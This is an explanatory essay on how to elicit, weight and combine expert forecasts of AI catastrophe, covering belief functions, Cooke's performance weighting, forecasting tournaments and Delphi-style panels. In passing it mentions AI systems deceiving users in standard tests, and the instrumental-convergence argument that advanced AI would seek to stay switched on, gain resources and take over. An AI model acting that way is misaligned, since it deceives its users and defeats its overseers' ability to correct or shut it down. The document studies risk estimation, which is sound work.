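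Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who say 15% and 20%. If neither assigns any mass to ignorance, their masses are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. They agree on a catastrophe with mass 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042, for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

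The results are very different if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance:

| What happens to the rest of each answer | Belief and Plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief and Plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence against | 0.042 and 0.042 | 0.03 and 0.32 |
| All ignorance | 0.32 and 1 | 0.32 and 1 |
| Evidence against, with each expert treated as 30% reliable | 0.078 and 0.58 | 0.076 and 0.59 |

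Belief depends much more on how the organiser treats the remainder than on which of the two rules they use. An organiser who didn't ask about ignorance can therefore get almost any Belief between 0.03 and 0.32 from the same two answers.

#### Why the evidence must be independent

Shafer calls independence the essential condition for Dempster's rule. Suppose ten experts each say 10% with no ignorance. The rule is then the same as Bayes' theorem with a starting probability of 50%, so it treats each answer as new evidence that multiplies the odds by 1/9. The combined odds are (1/9)¹⁰, a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. But if the ten had all read the same papers, their agreement would be no reason to move away from 10%.

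If each expert's remaining 90% is ignorance, combining the same ten answers raises the Belief to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This is because the rule treats the experts as ten separate sources that each provide some evidence of a catastrophe and none against it.

Dempster's rule can fail even when experts have separate evidence. If all ten started at 10% and then found nothing to change their minds, the combined answer should still be 10% by Bayes' theorem. To use Dempster's rule safely, the organiser must ask each expert only for what their own evidence adds to the common background. That is hard in AI safety, where most people know the same arguments and test results. Lohn accepts that Dempster's and Yager's rules don't suit experts who have judged the same evidence, and suggests logarithmic pooling, a method related to averaging, instead.

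Another weakness of Yager's rule is that the result can depend on the order in which the experts' answers are combined. Take three experts who report no ignorance and say 10%, 10% and 90%. Combining the two low answers first and then adding the high one gives a Belief of 0.17 with 0.10 against. Starting with one low answer and the high one, then adding the other low answer, gives a Belief of 0.09 with 0.82 against. To avoid this, the organiser should combine all the answers in one step. Order makes no difference with Dempster's rule, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) notes.

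### Zadeh's two doctors

Lohn concedes that having several combination rules, some with strange results, is an important shortcoming, and cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In Zadeh's best-known example, as described in the R package dst's *Zadeh Example*, two doctors examine one patient. The first gives meningitis 99% and a brain tumour 1%, while the second gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

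The exact percentages the doctors give hardly matter. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* includes a version with 90% and 10%, and the combined result is still certainty.

The same thing could happen with AI experts. If one expert gives 90% to no catastrophe and 10% to an engineered pandemic, and another gives 90% to an AI takeover and 10% to the pandemic, Dempster's rule assigns 100% to the pandemic.

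Defenders of the rule blame the doctors' answers. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero. If both are completely reliable, the tumour is the only possibility left, and Bayes' theorem with equal starting probabilities gives the same answer. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival rule, reports that Haenni defended the rule in this way, explaining why the example is misleading. It objects that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original.

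A little doubt about the doctors removes the paradox. If the organiser treats each as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each, the tumour 1% and ignorance 5%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this as a general solution, because users have no theory for deciding beforehand when to trust the rule, and discounting after a strange result is ad hoc. That objection is fair for a computer that combines sensor readings automatically, but a survey organiser can ask experts about their ignorance before anyone sees the result.

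Other rules treat the conflict differently. In the version with 90% and 10%, Yager's rule assigns 0.99 to ignorance. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* reports that Smets's rule assigns the same 0.99 to the possibility that the true diagnosis isn't on the list. The Dubois–Prade rule assigns 0.81 to "one of the two main diagnoses", which is probably what most people would conclude from the doctors' answers. None of these rules can show which doctor is right, so an organiser who finds a high conflict should go back to the experts.

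### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped to bring probability into artificial intelligence, objects that Belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. If Betty is reliable, her report proves that the tree fell, so the Belief of 90% is the probability that the evidence proves it. But an engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and a government wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. Shafer answers that the probability Pearl wants sometimes doesn't exist, because nobody has anything to construct it from.

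Pearl also shows that decisions based on Belief alone can be irrational. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin. If Paul learns what is in the sandwich, his Belief that he will win is 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. But before he learns this, his Belief is zero, because neither result of the toss would guarantee that he wins. If Paul acted on Belief, he would pay to find out what is in the sandwich, although knowing can't affect his chances.

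Under Pearl's principle, Paul's Belief should already be 50%. Shafer replies that the principle isn't convincing outside probability theory, and that sets of probabilities violate it too. White's painted coin in the last section is an example. So belief functions aren't the only method with this problem, but that doesn't help Paul. A decision-maker should at least look at Plausibility as well, which is 100% here.

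In another of Pearl's examples, a prisoner named Art knows that he or one of two other prisoners will be executed. The guard names one of the other two who will be released. Whichever name Art hears, Dempster's rule raises his Belief in his own execution from 1/3 to 1/2. The actual probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard chooses between names. Shafer answers that the rule doesn't apply because the evidence is biased, since the guard would never name Art. An AI company that publishes only the safety tests its model passes creates the same problem for anyone who combines its reports.

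The most important objection for surveys concerns conditional statements. Suppose an expert has support of 0.9 for "if AI progress is slow, there will be no catastrophe" and 0.7 for "if AI progress is rapid, there will be no catastrophe". Progress must be either slow or rapid, so the support for no catastrophe should be at least 0.7. Pearl shows that the usual way of encoding such rules gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Finer distinctions make the error worse, and in one of Pearl's examples, splitting a single group into four lowers the Belief from 0.63 to less than 0.06. An organiser who asks about several scenarios should keep the masses for each separate.

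Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl adds in the next sentence of the abstract that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness. Pearl notes that someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident, as if the 20% were evidence in favour. Belief functions can record this meaning directly. Pearl would use them to record what people say, then convert the record into ordinary probabilities before anyone makes a decision. This supports asking Lohn's questions but gives little support for combining the answers with Dempster's rule.

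### Can people answer these questions?

The closest experiments used an imaginary murder. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, trained people to express their judgments of legal evidence as belief functions and found that they could do so, with some limits. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, repeated the task with 66 graduate students and better training. The students judged 18 pieces of evidence about seven suspects, taking the pieces first one at a time and then in twos and threes. For example, one document showed that the victim had recently fired suspects A, B and E. The students divided a total of 1 among any groups of suspects, and could leave some unassigned to express ignorance.

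For single pieces of evidence, 95% of the answers put mass only on the suspects that the evidence pointed to or on ignorance, compared with 59% in 1994. The average mass on ignorance fell from 0.53 with one piece of evidence to 0.32 with two and 0.20 with three. The students seem to have understood the format and used the ignorance option sensibly, but they disagreed widely about how strong the evidence was. When suspects had no alibi, for instance, the average mass on them was 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

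The students also differed in how they handled conflicting evidence. On average they assigned 0.27 to ignorance, close to the 0.25 predicted from their earlier answers by Dempster's rule and well below the 0.44 predicted by Yager's. But about two-thirds of the answers were more extreme than either prediction, and only 25 students responded consistently. Of these, 17 gave answers that roughly matched Dempster's rule, and eight gave answers that roughly matched Yager's, assigning more to ignorance when the evidence conflicted. Two AI experts with the same evidence could therefore report very different levels of ignorance just because they react differently to contradictions.

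Consistency over time has been studied less. Curley reports that Jonathan Golden, in earlier experiments, asked people the same questions twice and found their numbers reliable, though with room for improvement.

Mitchell, Harp and Simkin (2013), in *A Knowledge Engineer's Comparison of Three Evidence Aggregation Methods*, tested whether the format affects the accuracy of answers. Over 324 rounds, 54 students learned how the shape of a block predicted its colour. Some then gave ordinary probabilities, some gave lower and upper bounds for a belief-function system, and others gave "certainty factors", a measure from an early medical program. The researchers built a simple computer system from each student's answers and used it to predict which of two colours was more likely for a given shape. The belief-function systems were right 95% of the time, those with certainty factors 93% and those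 with probabilities 85%. When the systems combined evidence from many blocks, the probability systems improved fastest. Mitchell and colleagues call the differences real but small. The students also had hundreds of rounds of feedback, which nobody will ever have for AI catastrophes.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AI experts answer Lohn's questions, or one that checks whether the same expert gives the same answers a month later. A web search for responses to the brief finds only CSET's own pages and a repost. Lohn admits that the answers may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but argues that the main benefit is clearer communication. An organiser could test that claim by showing readers either a panel's probabilities or its masses, then asking them what the experts disagree about.

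### The panel's evidence

Suppose the organiser of the invented panel gives the five experts a form with three boxes, and they answer as follows:

| Expert | Best guess | For (Belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.50 | 0.5005 |
| B | 1% | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| C | 5% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| D | 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
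| E | 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The numbers are chosen so that Lohn's formula reproduces each best guess. E's best guess is four times D's, even though E reports slightly less evidence for a catastrophe. Their guesses differ mainly because D reports substantial evidence against one, while E reports hardly any. Under Smets's rule, the five probabilities would range from 25% to 49%, so the highest would be about twice the lowest instead of 400 times.

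A's Plausibility of 50% looks odd beside the earlier range, in which A wouldn't accept a probability above 1%. When the organiser asks about this, A explains that half of the relevant evidence is missing, and that A expects the missing half to resemble the half already available. The range included that expectation but the Plausibility doesn't, so an organiser shouldn't substitute one for the other.

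Dempster's rule would combine the five experts' answers into a Belief of 1.7% and a Plausibility of 12%. But if each expert brought a colleague who had read the same papers and gave the same answers, the Plausibility would fall to 1.4% even though there was no new evidence. The organiser therefore publishes the five rows without combining them.

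## Test the experts on questions with known answers

The five experts in the invented panel have now given probabilities, ranges and evidence, but none of this shows whose judgement is good. Although nobody can check their forecasts of a catastrophe, the organiser can ask them seed questions, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. In performance weighting, the organiser then gives more weight to the experts who answer these questions well.

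The best-known way to test experts this way is the Classical Model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology. Since the late 1980s, analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

### How Cooke's method scores an expert

Cooke (2016) gives the full formulas in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. Experts answer the seed questions alongside the target questions, which are the ones the organiser cares about. Every question asks for a quantity, and the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for it.

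Suppose a seed question asks how much the FBI will report in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2026, and an expert answers $18 billion, $24 billion and $35 billion. These values divide the possible figures into four bins. The expert has given a 5% chance to a figure of $18 billion or less, 45% to one between $18 billion and $24 billion, 45% to one between $24 billion and $35 billion, and 5% to anything higher.

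Once all the answers are in, the analyst counts how many of them fell in each bin. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures the distance from that pattern with this formula:

statistic = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share the expert predicted (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). Σ adds up the results for the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing.

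If the answers fall 1, 9, 9, 1, every share equals its prediction and the statistic is 0. If they fall 5, 5, 5, 5, each share is 0.25, and the calculation is:

40 × [0.5 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.45)] = 40 × (0.805 − 0.294) = 20.4

The **calibration score** is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. It is a p-value, which the analyst reads from a standard table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A statistic of 0 gives a score of 1. The second expert's ranges contained only 10 of the 20 answers when they should have contained about 18, which gives a statistic of 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001.

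A short test can't distinguish overconfidence from bad luck very well. If there had been only eight seed questions, with two answers in each bin, the proportions would be the same but the score would be about 0.04, 300 times higher.

The **information score** is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over that interval:

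information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the interval that lies in bin i. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the questions.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off:

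weight = calibration score × information score, or 0 below the cut-off

The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. Cooke's method needs a cut-off so that, over a long enough series of questions, experts can expect the highest weight only by reporting their true beliefs.

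Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ by a small factor. An expert therefore can't make up for bad calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

### Weights for the invented panel

Suppose the five experts in the invented panel answer 20 seed questions, and the best cut-off turns out to be 0.2:

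| Expert | Answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 42% |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| C | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 52% |
| D | 1, 4, 14, 1 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| E | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 6% |

B's ranges were much too narrow. D's ranges were about the right width, but D's middle values were too low on 15 of the 20 questions. E's ranges were so wide that they contained every answer, which worsens both of E's scores.

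Averaging the experts' best guesses with these weights would lower the combined estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 11.2% to about 5%. If A and E had swapped test results, the estimate would rise to 19% instead. Anyone who uses such weights has to believe that the seed questions measure the right skill.

Luck also affects the scores. A perfectly calibrated expert can get any score from 0 to 1, and gets 0.5 on average. If two such experts took separate tests, one would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least three times as high as the other, whichever of them came out ahead. The gap between A's 1 and C's 0.62 is therefore very weak evidence about which of them is better.

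### Evidence that weighting helps

Usually nobody can answer the target questions, so researchers check the method on the seed questions instead. Scoring the weights on the same questions that produced them would overstate how well they work, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

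Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur less than once in five million trials.

Performance weighting had the advantage because it produced narrower ranges. Its average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. The narrower ranges are worth the lower score if the calibration carries over to the target question, but otherwise they make the forecast more precise without making it more reliable.

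Performance weights also brought the middle value of the forecast slightly closer to the truth. Across 570 predictions, a plain average of the experts' middle values was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the middle value of the performance-weighted forecast. It was also 1.46 times as far off as the middle value of an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions, so the weights themselves account for a difference of only about 13%. An organiser can get most of the benefit by asking every expert for a range and averaging the full distributions equally.

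Experts seem to differ in skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 5%. To test whether luck could explain the differences, Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled versions of each panel by randomly redistributing the answers to each question among its members. If the differences were only luck, a panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

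It is much harder to tell which expert on a particular panel deserves the weight. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights 560 times, once for each possible set of three omitted questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of them had no weight in some versions and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method in general but don't show that any particular set of weights is right.

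### The case for equal weights

Other researchers have found less benefit. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen, who first tested the method on held-back questions, found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

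These critics left out one seed question at a time, and Colson and Cooke show that this is unfair to performance weights. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of landing heads while another gives it 20%. If the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, the experts deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the expert who was wrong about the missing question always gets more weight.

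This is a good reply. Leaving out 20% of the questions should produce a milder form of the same bias, so the 42 wins in 49 studies may understate the advantage. On the other hand, Cooke co-wrote both of the large favourable studies, which evaluate the forecasts using the same scores that the method uses to set the weights. Some critics also doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists still disagree about whether performance weights are worthwhile.

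The advantage can shrink when conditions are difficult, as it did in a large study for the World Health Organization. In *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017) asked 73 experts around the world what share of each of 11 diseases came from different foods. One seed question was what rate of campylobacter infection the European Union would report for 2012. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 62% of cases.

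*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on the same project, puts the figure at 69% of 112 panels, compared with 97% in earlier studies. All these figures come from the same seed questions that set the weights, so they make performance weighting look better than it is. Many of the panels also shared members, so they are not 112 independent tests.

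Aspinall and colleagues analysed the scores of 72 experts and found that only four had a calibration score above 5%. They suggest the scores were low because newly trained interviewers had to question the experts remotely. But simply averaging each panel's answers still produced well-calibrated forecasts. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated but had about twice the information score. So an organiser who can't find good seed questions can still do reasonably well by weighting experts equally.

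### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) says the best seed questions ask for forecasts in the same field as the target. Forecasts in a neighbouring field are acceptable, and so are past figures from the same field that the experts can't have seen. Past figures from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

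Hanea and Nane give the example of a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on this combination, so analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. AI catastrophe has no relatives as close as that. The best an organiser can do is ask about different parts of the problem:

| Part of the problem | Possible seed question |
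|---|---|
| Capability | What will the next model from a leading laboratory score on a particular benchmark? |
| Behaviour | In what percentage of runs will that model deceive its users in a standard test? |
| Harm | How much will the FBI report in losses from cyber-enabled crime this year? |
| Response | How many days will it take developers to fix half of the serious flaws on a given list? |

An expert on machine learning may do well on questions about capability and badly on questions about how quickly companies fix flaws, so the organiser should include all four kinds of question and report the scores for each kind separately.

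Asking only about benchmarks would also violate the method's assumption that the questions are independent. If AI progresses faster than expected, scores on many benchmarks will be higher than expected too. In the extreme case where all 20 questions depend only on the speed of progress, a perfectly calibrated expert would have a 5% chance of seeing every answer land in the top bin. The formula would count this as 20 separate mistakes and give the expert a score of practically zero.

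Another problem is that seed questions about benchmark scores ask for ranges, while the panel has to estimate the probability that an event will happen. Hanea and Nane advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target question, because people who are good at one kind of estimate may not be good at another. In two studies, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how the quantities were related.

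The organiser could instead use events as seed questions, but testing small probabilities takes many events. Suppose expert A gives each event on a list a 0.1% chance, expert B gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If the events are independent, it would take about 330 of them to favour A's figure over B's by 20 to 1.

Experts are easier to test on quantities that feed into an estimate of risk. For a model of cyberattacks like the one by Murray and colleagues, an organiser could test experts on tactics with known success rates before asking them about new tactics.

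Researchers have used Cooke's method this way for forecasts in other fields. For *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (2019), Colson, Megiddo and colleagues asked experts in late 2016 what percentage of certain infections would resist antibiotics in 2018, 2021 and 2026. The 10 seed questions came from European surveillance data on the same kind of resistance. Like AI experts, these experts had to allow for changes in technology and policy, such as new drugs, but they were forecasting something that hospitals already measured every year.

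Colson, Megiddo and colleagues count more than 80 applications of Cooke's method. Cooke's own list, which runs to November 2016, has sections on nuclear safety, public health, aviation, information security, natural hazards, climate and banking. It has no section on AI, and none of the 33 more recent studies that Cooke describes in detail are about AI.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasters did

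The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a seed test for AI catastrophe, because the same people forecast both short-term questions and extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many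 questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

On AI, both groups expected too little progress. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
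| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. This is some evidence for trusting the experts' 3% probability of extinction from AI over the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it is much weaker than four unrelated successes would be, because the outcomes largely reflect one trend, the rapid improvement of language models.

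The experts may also have done better simply because specialists expect their own fields to move quickly. In climate technology, where progress was slower than expected, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with their views on long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would therefore probably have made little difference to the tournament's estimate of extinction risk. Short-term accuracy could still matter, because thirty-eight questions, many of them about hydrogen prices or nuclear weapons, may be too few to measure the relevant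 skill.

More answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. These answers will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, but 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Experts can forecast a benchmark score by extending a trend from many past results. To forecast a catastrophe, they also have to predict what people will do with more capable systems, whether those systems will act against their users, whether anyone will notice in time and whether the response will work. An expert can be excellent at forecasting benchmark scores and have no special insight into these other questions.

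The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that most of the disagreement is about something other than the pace of AI progress. The experts' median probability of extinction was about nine times the superforecasters' when neither group was asked to assume anything about AI progress, and six times when both assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. If the superforecasters had predicted every benchmark correctly, they might well have raised their estimate of extinction risk, but most of the gap would probably have remained.

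Seed questions about how governments react to an AI accident, or how long a dangerous flaw goes unnoticed, can narrow this gap in relevance because they are closer to the target than questions about test scores. But contained accidents may be a poor guide to an uncontrolled one. A catastrophe is hard to forecast partly because of the size of the possible harm, and the answers to all seed questions come from a world where no AI catastrophe has happened.

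### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters, randomly assigned to teams, predict the other teams' median forecasts. They would use it for existential risks, where ordinary scoring would take decades or, after an extinction, be impossible.

The idea is that each team should expect the other to study the question carefully and reach a sensible answer. Since the teams can't communicate, each can best predict the other's answer by studying the question just as carefully. If both reason like this, everyone does best by looking for the truth. Karger and colleagues say that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy are highly correlated on short-term questions. They suggest using both measures whenever possible, so that organisers can keep checking whether they agree.

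Karger and colleagues recognise a weakness in this reasoning, which is that teams are scored only against what the other team thinks, not against an objective truth. If both teams expect each other to write 1% because it is a natural-looking small number, both will score perfectly without having studied anything. Teams could also agree on an answer beforehand. Karger and colleagues want to design the rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing, for instance by choosing forecasters with a strong record and separating the teams.

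Good rules can't remove errors that both teams share. If every superforecaster underestimates AI progress, as most did in 2022, they will predict each other's answers well but all be wrong. Someone with good evidence for 20% who expects the other team to say 1% will get the best score by writing 1%. The method therefore discourages the forecasts an organiser most needs, unless people give their own probability separately.

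In the invented panel, the organiser could ask E to predict the median of the other four experts' best guesses, which is 3%. If E predicted about 3%, the organiser would know that E understands how the others see the question and still believes 40%. That would be useful to know before a discussion, but it isn't a reason to give E's 40% more weight.

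## Run the panel and find out why its members disagree

An organiser can use seed questions to help weight the experts, but has to choose the experts first. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', so the result of a mixed panel depends heavily on how many of each the organiser invites.

### Who counts as an expert

No profession studies AI catastrophe as a whole. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but few of them have studied how pandemics spread or how governments behave in a crisis. People who work full-time on AI safety know the arguments best, but many chose the job because they already thought the danger was serious. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who thought that useful estimates require people with deep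 knowledge of both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Such people are rare, and the participants saw superforecasters as a partial substitute, but some doubted that generalists could judge questions such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

The people who agree to take part are not a neutral sample either. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. The experts could still be right, but if many of them learned about the subject from the same books and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who learned about it independently. An organiser can at least ask all members how they came to the subject and publish the results with and without those who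 share a background.

Many AI researchers are barely familiar with the arguments about AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. A third of the respondents knew little more than the name of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend) or had never heard of it, and 63% knew as little about instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, and it is central to most arguments that AI could take over.

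Field finds two clusters of views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The tool group was less familiar with safety research.

The clusters overlap more than you would expect from their names. Field links two beliefs whenever their correlation reaches a modest 0.25. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The survey also doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to learn them. About ten respondents were safety researchers,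 most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they would produce some of the correlation between knowing the concepts and worrying by themselves.

It is still sensible to give every panel member the same briefing, written by people on both sides, before asking for a probability. Otherwise two experts may both answer 1%, one after weighing an argument that the other has never heard.

### Delphi and IDEA

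The 272-expert study of AI risks used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments after each round, until the answers settle. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous colleague, but three rounds typically take three to four months.

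The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts answer privately, talk to each other, then answer privately again. When Murray and colleagues apply it to AI-assisted cyberattacks, they combine only the second set of answers. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to reach agreement.

In a typical question from their study, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. They then use the four-step range question to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could write a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Superforecasters join the discussion to probe the experts' reasons. Modeling one type of attack can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

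Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would approve whatever they sent. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with written reasons, after falsifying three of them, and the expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person, working in a field with plenty of past cases. Nobody could run the same test on probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows which ones are false.

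Panels that follow the same procedure can reach different answers. In an earlier study by members of the same team, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help people write malware. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' averages were 16.6 percentage points apart, with one panel consistently lower. Either the members' views differed from the start or the separate discussions led the panels to different estimates. An organiser with enough experts should therefore run two panels separately and publish both results.

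### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues went further and recruited people because they disagreed. Their adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ, ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

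These are the two groups whose 250-fold gap Lohn tried to explain with arithmetic. They forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
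|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

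The gap shrank from 250-fold to about 170-fold, and not all of that was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release.

The organisers concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point the concerned group made in its own defence, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission is serious because someone who thinks survival requires many things to go right will multiply very different probabilities from someone who thinks catastrophe requires many things to go wrong.

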